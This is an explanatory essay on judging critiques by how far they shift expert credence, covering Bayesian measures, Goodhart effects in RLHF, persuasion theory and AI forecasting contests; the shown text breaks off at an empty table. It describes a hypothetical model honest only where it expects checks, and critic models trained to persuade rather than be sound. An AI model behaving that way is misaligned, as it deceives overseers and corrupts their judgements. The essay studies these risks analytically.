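# Judging a critique by how far it changes expert opinion, and how to tell persuasion from correctness

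## Why judge a critique by whether it changes a reader's mind?

A critique gives reasons why a position (a claim, argument or proposal) is wrong or poorly supported. Readers can check some critiques directly, as a programmer checks a reported bug by running the program. Where no such check exists, one substitute is to ask informed readers how confident they were in the position before and after reading the critique, and to treat a large change as a sign of quality. This method has become more tempting now that AI systems write critiques, including critiques of plans for keeping AI systems safe.

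Suppose a researcher works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. She proposes training a model to answer honestly on questions people can check, and relying on that honesty to carry over to questions they can't. She gives this a 70% chance of working. An AI system then objects that a model could learn to be honest only where it expects a check, and that the training would reward this behavior just as well. Nobody can test the proposal yet, because the models that would need it don't exist. After considering the objection, she lowers her estimate to 40%.

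Her credence is her degree of confidence, written as a probability from 0 to 1. The credence shift is her credence after reading minus her credence before, here 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. Other ways to compute the size of a change can give different results.

That shift is some evidence that the critique is sound. She knows the field, had reasons for her 70%, and presumably tried to answer the objection before changing her mind, so an objection that rested on an elementary mistake would probably not have persuaded her. The strength of this evidence depends on how often unsound critiques would also move her this far. If half of all sound critiques would do so but only a tenth of unsound ones, her shift multiplies the odds that the critique is sound by five. If 40% of unsound critiques would do so, the factor is only 1.25, and her shift is almost no evidence about the critique. She can't tell by introspection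 which of these situations she is in.

### Where nobody can confirm the bug

Code can provide the missing ground truth, an accepted answer against which to check a judgement. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. In one example, a function should open files only inside a directory named "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT points out that a path in a directory with a similar name would also pass the check. Anyone who doubts this can create "/safedir2" and try to open a file in it with the function.

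The OpenAI team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and record what they had done, so that the team could check whether a critique caught the known bug. Raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug. The team did this because style affects which critiques people prefer, and because raters may struggle to verify obscure claims and may not notice what a critique has missed. All of these problems return when there is no inserted bug to check against.

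Whether the alignment proposal would work is, for now, a conceptual question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, use the term for questions that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Free will is a standard example, but the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify, because a proof would settle it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defines conceptual research similarly, by the tools available for evaluating it. Einstein's relativity took an enormous conceptual leap, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check it with observations and mathematics. Evaluators of conceptual research are left with "just thinking about it", and Carlsmith considers humanity's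 record there much weaker. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of his essay made the point more bluntly, writing that bad scientific ideas can die, "while bad philosophy ideas live forever".

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that much of alignment research can't be checked directly, because nobody can safely put a dangerous system where it could do serious harm and observe whether it does. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about the real thing. Some of these judgements lack clear criteria and are also ones that people systematically get wrong. Such systematic errors are a problem for using credence shifts to judge critiques, because credence shifts are human judgements too.

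Still, the method has the advantage that nobody needs to know whether the proposal works. Cooper and colleagues defend the related idea that evaluating an argument is easier and less contentious than evaluating the conclusion. They describe a critique whose raters, after discussion, largely agreed on how strong it was but held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. If experts can recognize a good objection without knowing the final answer, changes in their opinions should partly reflect how good the objection is.

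### Persuasive, sound, right and useful

Someone who calls a critique good may mean that it is persuasive (it shifts its readers' views), that it is sound (its reasons are true and count against the position), that its conclusion is true, or that it is useful (reading it helps the reader do something better). Researchers who build software to grade arguments draw similar distinctions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) collects definitions under which an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion, effective if it persuades its target audience, and reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept.

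For any two of the four properties, a critique can have one and lack the other. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a mock proof that moral conclusions follow from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds right, and Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, judged it an excellent critique. But the premise only reports what Dahlia believes, which is a plain fact about her. A better critique objects that the second premise is itself a moral claim, because it implies that her moral beliefs are true. The first critique persuaded one model without being sound. It also reached a true conclusion, that the proof fails, for a worthless reason.

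A sound critique can also move a reader away from the truth. Suppose someone argues that there are infinitely many prime numbers because nobody has found the largest one. A critic correctly replies that failing to find a thing doesn't prove its absence. But there are infinitely many primes, as Euclid proved, so a reader who had relied on the bad argument and now drops to 50% confidence in its conclusion has moved further from the truth. The same could happen to the alignment researcher. The objection might refute her reason for expecting honesty to carry over, and honesty might carry over anyway, for a reason she hasn't thought of.

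A critic can also be right and persuade nobody. Bowkis and colleagues note that 19th-century physicists widely accepted, without supporting evidence, that light waves traveled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. A physicist who rejected the aether in 1880 would have been right but would probably have persuaded few colleagues.

Usefulness separates from the other three just as easily:

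- McAleese and colleagues compare two critiques of the same buggy program. One describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim, and the other contains only two minor quibbles, both accurate. The critique with the error in it is arguably the more useful.
- The alignment researcher might stay at 70% and add a test for models that behave well only under observation. The critique has then improved her work with a credence shift of zero.
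- "This will never work", with no reasons attached, may well be true. It gives her nothing to fix.

Of the qualities on the list, a credence shift measures only persuasiveness. Using it to judge a critique assumes that, for well-informed readers, persuasiveness tracks soundness closely enough to stand in for it.

### What else moves a reader

The persuasion confound is the problem that a credence shift mixes the effect of a critique's soundness with the effect of everything else that makes it convincing. (A confound, in an experiment, is another cause that varies along with the one under study.) Students of argument have long lists of such causes; *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) names arrangement, clarity, emotional appeal and the author's credibility among the sources of an argument's persuasive power. For experts reading critiques on a hard question, these seem the likeliest suspects:

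- Fluency. Clear prose is easy to follow, and a reader can mistake the ease for correctness.
- Confident tone. "X is wrong for reasons A, B and C" and "X may not hold for reasons A, B and C" offer exactly the same reasons. Cooper and colleagues tell their raters to give both versions the same score for strength. A reader who just reports a credence has no such instruction.
- Volume of claims. Ten objections feel heavier than one, even if nine of them fail. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks.
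- The author's reputation. Cooper and colleagues began hiding the source of each critique from raters fairly early in their project, because it was "an obvious confounder". Even then, raters could often recognize text by a language model.
- Reader fatigue. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers who must get through large quantities of AI-written research to miss more mistakes. Fatigue can also work the other way, if the reader gives up before reaching the good objection.
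- One-sided selection of true facts. Say a method has passed seventeen tests and failed three, and a critique describes the three failures accurately and leaves out the rest. Every sentence in it is true. A reader who knows only those three failures will end up too pessimistic, and no amount of fact-checking will turn up an error.

Some of this is reasonable. If a critic has been right many times before, it makes sense for a reader to shift a little on hearing that she objects, even before reading the objection. But the shift then partly reflects trust in the critic, so it gives an onlooker weaker evidence about whether her reasons are good. The confound also causes good work to be underrated, because a sound critique written in clumsy prose by an unknown author shifts readers less than it should.

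### When the measure becomes the target

So far the critic has not been optimized for the measure, but training can change that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to shape a language model's behavior, and it was used to train CriticGPT. The critic model writes several critiques of the same answer, and contractors rate them. Because training needs scores for far more critiques than people could read, the developers use these ratings to train another model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a critique. They then adjust the critic over many rounds so that its critiques score higher with the reward model. A critique's soundness affects this training only to the extent that the raters notice it. If the developers replaced the ratings with credence shifts, they would be training the critic to change minds.

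A measure can work well on ordinary critiques and fail once critics are trained to score well on it. As a toy case, suppose a critique's effect on a reader is the sum of its soundness and its polish, each worth up to 10 points. Ordinary critiques vary in both, so the ones that move readers most will tend to be sounder than average. If a critic is then trained to raise the total, the result depends on the position it is critiquing. If the position has only one small flaw, soundness can contribute perhaps 2 points, and once the critic has found that flaw, all further gains must come from polish. If the position is correct and well argued, all the gains must come from polish. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

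Researchers have watched reward models fail in roughly this way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize an influential 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a fixed model in place of human judges so that they could see the "true" score as well as the reward model's prediction of it. As training moved the model away from its starting point, the true score first rose, like the square root of the distance, and then declined. Aouad and colleagues add the amount of rating data to the picture. In their analysis the achievable gain grows roughly as

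√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the distance that the developers allow. Beyond *K* ≈ log *M*, further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The logarithm makes more data a slow remedy: doubling the useful distance takes the square of the number of comparisons, say a million where a thousand sufficed before, and the gain then grows by a factor of only about 1.4.

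Even that may be optimistic for critiques. The "true" score in these experiments is a stand-in for human preference, so they measure the gap between a reward model and the judges it imitates. Critiques have a second gap, between what convinces the judges and what is sound. Collecting more ratings from the same judges narrows only the first.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case of this divergence, in which a legal-reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, that reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. The researchers deliberately built the reward out of surface features, so the result is evidence of how thoroughly training can exploit a shallow measure, but not that expert readers are that shallow.

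*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimizing an imperfect measure stays useful when exceptional quality is more common than an exceptional mismatch between the measure and the goal. As extreme mismatches come to dominate, optimizing becomes useless and eventually harmful. For critiques, the corresponding question is whether some texts convince experts far more than their merits justify, and whether training can find them. A sample of ordinary critiques can't settle this, because it would hardly ever include such texts.

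Bowkis and colleagues expect that training a system on human approval will leave it mostly with the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers mark down the mistakes they notice, so training removes those and leaves the others. In the earlier example, the share of unsound critiques that can move the researcher from 70% to 40% could rise from 10% towards 40%, and she might notice no difference when reading them.

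## How is a change in confidence measured, and what does its size show?

The alignment researcher's drop from 0.70 to 0.40 is a raw shift of −0.30. If a colleague who started at 0.95 reads the same objection and finds it as strong as she did, his confidence should fall only to about 0.84, a drop of about 0.11. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A raw difference in probability therefore depends partly on how good the critique seemed and partly on where the reader started.

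To separate the two, write *H* for "the proposal works" and *C* for the fact that she has met this objection. Bayes' rule gives her new credence in each possibility:

P(*H* | *C*) = P(*C* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*C*)

P(not *H* | *C*) = P(*C* | not *H*) × P(not *H*) / P(*C*)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(*C*). The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so what remains is

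odds after = odds before × P(*C* | *H*) / P(*C* | not *H*)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The researcher's odds went from 0.70/0.30 ≈ 2.33 to 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67, which implies a ratio of about 0.29. In other words, she reacted as if an objection this good were three and a half times as likely to turn up against a proposal that fails as against one that works. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives the other common measure, the log-odds shift:

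ln(odds after) − ln(odds before) = ln(likelihood ratio)

Hers is about −1.25, and so is her colleague's. The same ratio produces very different raw shifts:

| Credence before | Credence after | Raw shift | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 | −1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | −0.11 | −1.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −1.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.19 | −1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −1.25 |

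When critics are scored by the raw change in readers' confidence, they score highest with readers whose confidence starts somewhere in the middle and very low with readers who are already nearly sure.

Log odds have their own problems near 0 and 1. A reader who goes from 0.99 to 0.98 has roughly halved her odds, which is as large a log-odds shift as going from 0.50 to 0.33, yet few people mean much by the difference between 98% and 99%. A reader who answers 0 or 1 has infinite log odds, so an analyst has to cap extreme answers, and the choice of cap can affect which critique scores higher.

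The ratio of 0.29 describes how strongly the researcher reacted, which may have been more or less than the critique deserved. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If readers of critiques do the same, shifts in their confidence understate the difference between a weak objection and a strong one.

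### Why a reader can't expect to be moved

Before she opens a critique, the researcher should expect her credence afterwards to be 0.70 on average. If she expected it to end up lower, she would already have a reason to lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this from the rules of probability. For any evidence *E* that she might or might not see,

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

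Suppose an expert's confidence in a claim is 0.70, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that a critique contains an objection serious enough to lower it to 0.25. If the critique contains no such objection, her confidence has to rise to 0.75, because 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.70.

In this example she can predict the direction of her shift quite well, since it will be upwards nine times out of ten. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a 2019 essay, warns against overlooking this, using the example of a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Each observation that fits the law raises their credence a little, while a single counterexample, which they consider unlikely, would destroy it. Only the probability-weighted average of the shifts has to be zero.

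A failed critique should therefore usually raise a reader's credence, because a capable critic looked for a flaw and found little. Readers whose credences only ever fall or stay the same are making a version of the mistake that Yudkowsky's essay illustrates with witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, wrote in 1631 that the courts took both a prisoner's fear and her lack of fear as proof of guilt.

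Suppose that, over a hundred critiques of many different positions, a critic lowers readers' confidence by 0.10 on average. If readers could have known this in advance, they should have lowered their confidence by 0.10 as soon as they heard that the critic had objected. Either they were too confident beforehand, which would make the critic a useful corrective, or they are too easily moved by the critiques, which is what the persuasion confound would produce. The average shift is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

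Some predictable changes in confidence are not a sign of irrationality. Forty people who read the same critique of a position may all become less confident in it because they all received the same evidence. Someone who disagrees with a reader can also expect the reader's view to move. *Information Validates the Prior* proves a theorem like this about two people with different starting beliefs, Anne and Bob. Under certain conditions, Anne expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her own. A commenter on the forum post *What's BLUF?* similarly notes that if an event is going to happen, someone who gives it 60% should on average move towards 100% as evidence comes in. So a critic who is sure that a position is wrong can expect to win readers over without inconsistency, whether or not the critic is right, but readers can't consistently expect their own views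 to shift that way.

Researchers have turned the principle into tests that need no ground truth. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to many belief changes:

change in credence = β₁ × credence before + β₀ + error

For a rational reasoner, the slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They had language models reason about forecasting questions, posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept conference papers given the reviews. A separate model scored the credence expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups. Steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. The study didn't demonstrate that link for paper decisions, the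 task closest to judging critiques. The researchers attribute this to noise in the acceptance decisions.

A negative slope is harder to interpret. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, interprets it as over-reaction. But careless answers can also produce it, because a reader who writes 0.80 when she means 0.70 will probably give a lower number next time. If a critic lowers every reader's confidence by 0.10 regardless of where they started, β₁ stays at zero and only β₀ changes, so a test of critics must also measure the average shift.

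*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares how much people change their minds with how much certainty they gain. It defines movement as the sum of squared changes in credence over time, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the credence. For a rational reader, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example above, the researcher's uncertainty starts at 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and ends at 0.1875 whether her credence moves to 0.75 or 0.25, a fall of 0.0225. Her expected movement is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45², which is also 0.0225.

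When Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to over three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justified. Readers who repeatedly go from 0.70 to 0.40 would fail the test badly, because they change their minds each time and end up less certain than before. But the test would not detect readers who always go from 0.50 to 0.75, even though their shift is perfectly predictable.

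The conservation rule holds for probabilities but not for log odds. In the example, the average log-odds shift is slightly positive, about +0.03, even though the researcher is perfectly rational. So it makes sense to use log odds to compare readers with different starting points, and raw differences in probability to check whether a critic's readers shift in one direction on average.

### Steering a judge with honest evidence

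*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a rational reader can still be manipulated, even though conservation means that nobody can change her confidence on average. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both believe there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she puts the chance at 50% or more. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but by law he must report the full result truthfully.

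The judge never convicts without an investigation, and she convicts 30% of the time with a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 are guilty and how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her average belief is still 30%, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so a persuader with complete freedom to design the evidence can produce any pattern of beliefs that averages out to the starting belief.

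The same numbers apply to critiques. A panel might give each research proposal a 70% chance of working and drop any whose chance falls to 50%. A critic who wants proposals dropped could choose a test that every flawed proposal fails, along with three in seven good ones. The panel would then drop 60 of every 100 proposals, although only 30 are flawed, and its average confidence across all 100 would still be 70%.

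Much therefore depends on how the critic is rewarded for a shift. If the reward is the average drop in credence, a critic facing such a panel has nothing to gain, because the average can't change. If the reward comes when a reader crosses a threshold, the critic gains by designing the evidence around that threshold. Rewarding the size of a shift in either direction works better. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal for the persuader whenever the reward is a convex function of belief (one whose graph never bends downwards), and the absolute size of a shift is such a function.

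But the judge in this theory knows how the evidence came about. Kamenica (2019) describes the field as the study of decision-makers who understand how information is generated and react to it rationally. The reader of a critique usually doesn't see the objections the critic tried and discarded, or the tests that went against the critic. If the judge mistook the prosecutor's investigation for an infallible one, she would convict the same 60 people but be certain that each was guilty, and her average belief in guilt would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The prosecutor could then win even more convictions with an investigation that incriminated everybody. The theorem limits what honest evidence can do to a reader who allows for its selection, but it implies little about a reader who doesn't.

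A reader who knows that a critic selects its arguments can roughly correct for this. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* recommends estimating how convincing a case to expect given the selection, then updating on the difference between that and the case one sees. An AI critic that has searched through thousands of possible objections will find something plausible to say about almost any proposal, so if its best objection is merely plausible, the researcher should perhaps raise their confidence in the proposal to 0.75. The essay also warns against ignoring selected arguments altogether, since a valid mathematical proof is still valid if its author never looked for a disproof. It is hard to know how convincing a case to expect from an unfamiliar critic.

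### Collecting the two numbers

The obvious procedure is to ask each reader for a credence before and after they read the critique. The main alternative is to give the critique to a random half of the readers and ask everyone only once, afterwards. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) lists three reasons why researchers have been wary of asking twice. The first question can prime people to focus on particular considerations. People may want their second answer to look consistent with their first. They may also guess what the study is for and answer accordingly (a demand effect).

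Asking readers only after they have read the critique avoids these problems but requires many more readers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six survey experiments and found no significant difference in the effects they measured. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 1,000 people if it asks once and roughly 200 to 600 if it asks twice. Jordan and colleagues then ran six experiments on each of three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in all, and found that asking twice slightly shrinks the measured effects. They still recommend asking twice for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias.

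Those respondents were answering questions about topics such as foreign aid and genetically modified food. An expert who has defended a proposal in print and has just written "70%" on a form may feel a stronger pull towards consistency. But researchers will rarely find even 200 experts, so they will probably have to ask each one twice anyway. They shouldn't just ask readers whether the critique changed their minds, because in one of the 2021 experiments, many students whose answers had changed reported that their opinions had not.

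Control readers answer both times without reading the critique, which shows how much credences change for other reasons. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how far they agreed with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid", had them talk to a language model, and asked again. The model argued for the claim if the person had started at 50 or below on a scale of 100, and against it otherwise. Control participants rated the same kind of claim but talked about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This design needs a control group because if someone carelessly answers 60 when she means 45, the model argues against the claim, and when she answers 45 the second time, it seems to have persuaded her. The same thing can happen in a study of critiques that recruits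 only readers who say they are confident in the position. A good control group for that study might read a neutral account of the position, about as long as the critique, since thinking about a claim again can itself change a credence.

The measured change also depends on when people are asked. Moore and colleagues also asked for a rating after every message from the model. About half the people they tracked hardly moved, with an average final shift of 0.039. The rest moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back, ending with an average shift of 0.437. The clustering method sorts people into however many groups the researchers ask for, so the real division may be less sharp. A single average of about 0.23 would describe almost nobody in either group. A study that asked only after the first message or two would have recorded a larger effect than one that waited.

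For critiques, it seems worth asking the reader again after a few weeks how confident she is. A shift that has faded by then is ambiguous, because she may have found a flaw in the objection, or may have forgotten a good objection and gone back to her old view.

### Sharing credit among several critiques

Most positions attract more than one critique. Suppose the colleague who starts at 0.95 reads two independent objections, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.29. His confidence falls to 0.84 after the first and to 0.61 after the second. Raw shifts give the second critic more than twice as much credit as the first for an equally strong objection. Log odds give both critics equal credit, regardless of which objection he reads first.

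Real readers also get tired and annoyed, and the first critique may affect how they interpret the second. Log odds can't correct for these effects, but randomizing the order for each reader at least spreads any advantage of position across the critiques.

Credit is harder to divide between critiques that overlap, because each one's share depends on which is read first. Suppose critique A alone would lower the researcher's confidence from 0.70 to 0.40, and critique B, which makes much the same point less clearly, would lower it to 0.45. After reading both, she is at 0.38. If she reads A first, A gets 0.30 of the drop and B gets 0.02. If she reads B first, B gets 0.25 and A gets 0.07. Averaging over the two orders gives A 0.185 and B 0.135, which add up to the total drop of 0.32. This average is known in game theory as the Shapley value. It also handles critiques that work only together, such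 as one showing that a proof depends on a certain lemma and another showing that the lemma is false. Either alone might not move a reader, so without averaging, whichever came second would get all the credit.

The rule requires many readers, because each expert can read a critique for the first time only once. Five critiques have 120 possible orders, and each order needs fresh readers, so in practice a study would sample a few orders and accept a noisier estimate. Critics can also game the rule. If two critics submit the same objection, each gets half the credit, but if one of them submits it twice in different words, that critic gets two thirds. Crediting each critique only with what it adds to those already submitted would remove the reward for copies, but critics would then race to submit first. Asking experts to rate how much each critique should matter, instead of recording how far it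 moved them, avoids the need for fresh readers but relies on a different kind of judgement.

### A better-founded 70%

A critique can leave a credence much better supported without changing it. Suppose the researcher's 0.70 rests on ten earlier training projects like hers, of which seven worked. A critic objects that ten is too few and points her to ninety more, of which sixty-three worked. Her credence is still 0.70, so both the raw shift and the log-odds shift are zero, but it now rests on a hundred projects. One more failure would have lowered her original estimate to 7 in 11, or 0.64, but would now lower it only to 70 in 101, or 0.69. Philosophers call a credence resilient when further evidence of this kind would change it little.

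A critique can also leave confidence unchanged when it contains both a good objection and the material for answering it, or when it refutes a bad reason for a conclusion and supplies a good one. If the critic of the bad argument about primes had added Euclid's proof, the reader could have stayed nearly 100% confident, with far better grounds. Augenblick and Rabin's measures also miss these gains, because they too use only the credence, which hasn't changed.

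A study could test how resilient readers' confidence is by asking how far a specific future result would change it, or by observing how they respond to the next critique. But stubborn readers also change their confidence very little. A researcher who has seen a hundred cases and a colleague who has stopped listening might both stay at 0.70 through the next five objections. To tell them apart, the study would have to examine their reasons or vary the quality of the objections, since a strong enough objection should still move the researcher.

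## What happened when organizations paid for or recorded shifts in expert opinion?

In 2022 and 2023, two charitable funders ran contests for arguments that would change their staff's minds about AI, and a research institute recorded experts' credences before and after months of debate. The contests produced almost no public data on credence shifts, and the shifts the institute recorded were small.

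### Half a million dollars for a changed mind

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its AI Worldview Prize in September 2022. Its staff thought that their views on AI, which guided hundreds of millions of dollars, had received too little outside scrutiny. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement with colleagues, gave the probabilities he assigned to three claims and the values that would trigger a payment. All three claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

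| Claim | Beckstead's credence | Pays $500,000 | Pays $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Going from 60% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of 0.29, the same as the alignment researcher's drop from 70% to 40%. Alarming arguments had to shift the odds more than reassuring ones to win. On the first claim, a reassuring analysis could win $1.5 million if it divided Beckstead's odds by about 6, while an alarming one had to multiply them by 17.

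Thresholds also affect what contestants choose to write. One commenter pointed out that a threshold gives someone with evidence on both sides a reason to present only one, and proposed paying a fixed sum per unit of movement instead. Another replied that small movements are worth much less than a fixed rate would pay. If a funder splits its budget evenly between preparing for early and late AGI, a one-point change in its credence redirects 1% of the budget and makes that money about 1% better spent. A ten-point change redirects ten times as much money and improves the use of each dollar ten times as much, so it is worth about a hundred times as much. Paying by the square of the shift would reflect this and remove the threshold. It is also a convex reward, which favors full disclosure when readers understand how the critic chose the evidence.

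A more basic objection was that the fund was paying for changes of opinion rather than for better-founded views. A commenter asked whether a large but poorly supported change could beat a smaller, more robust one, and how much the judges would consider soundness. The organizers answered that plausibility, argumentation and soundness would all affect how far their probabilities moved. They had used probabilities because this seemed the easiest way to identify ideas that could change their priorities. But this answer assumes that the judges can recognize soundness. If an unsound analysis had fooled Beckstead, it would have moved his probabilities as far as a sound one, and the fund would have paid for it.

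Another commenter wanted the fund to also reward work that made its current estimates more resilient, since a funder with firmer views might reasonably spend more of its money now. The organizers thought this would be hard to communicate, and that seeing the best arguments for quite different views would do the most to make their own more robust. Some prizes did not require any particular shift, including $200,000 for an analysis that the fund considered the new canonical critique of its position.

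As a check on the judges, the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. was to select a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in short-range forecasting tournaments. The panel would independently review some of the most popular entries. If it thought an entry deserved a large prize that the fund had not awarded, the fund would pay the author at least $200,000. Beckstead acknowledged that contestants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that the spending was a mistake. The panel protected contestants against this, but because it could only add prizes, it could not correct for judges who were persuaded too easily.

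Several potential contestants complained that they didn't know what Beckstead's numbers were based on. One feared that the fund would receive rebuttals of arguments it had never relied on, and would take their failure as strong evidence that it was right. A failed critique should usually make a reader more confident in their view, but only if it had a fair chance of addressing the reader's actual reasons.

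Nobody found out how the judges would have behaved, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely.

### Six winners who moved the judges little

Open Philanthropy, another funder of work on AI risk, opened a similar contest in March 2023. Its judges looked for essays that would substantively inform a panelist's thinking. An essay could do this by changing the panelist's central estimate of when AGI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was, or the shape of the probability distribution around that estimate. An essay could also win without shifting anybody's credence, by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux, a question whose answer would change the panelist's view.

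Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winners, who shared $225,000. Two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. One argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within thirty years, and the other that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems will suddenly outgrow the methods that keep them safe. Schukraft wrote that the judges didn't endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning entries. They rejected the conclusions of some entries but liked their crisp arguments, which are easier for others to engage with.

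Schukraft didn't publish the judges' credences with the results. Some readers took the list of winners to mean that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI, and one was quite upset. Schukraft replied that staff held a range of views, and that the entries together had not changed even the judges' views very much. The contest had asked for the best challenges to the organization's outlook, so the winners were naturally more skeptical than the judges.

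This is one organizer's impression, not a measurement. The judges had asked to have their minds changed, yet the six essays they selected from 135 apparently did so only a little. An onlooker therefore can't infer from a prize that an essay shifted the judges' credences.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on a forecasting tournament. Schukraft called the report "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The tournament had recorded how much experts and skilled forecasters disagreed and how little they persuaded each other.

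### A tournament designed to persuade

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the design of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects related to the risks, considered 59 questions. They first submitted forecasts on their own, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and after a second round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again.

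The organizers also gave participants incentives to share persuasive arguments. Even so, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was largest for AI.

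Readers of the results doubted that the debate was a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant admitted that he was unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had forgotten that smart people disagreed. Another reported that team engagement fell during the tournament.

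### Eight weeks, 22 people

To test these explanations, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The organizers expected the eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

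Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and met every two weeks in pairs, one from each side. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour calls in which the pair had to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. Most of the skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues recorded these credences in an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

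| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
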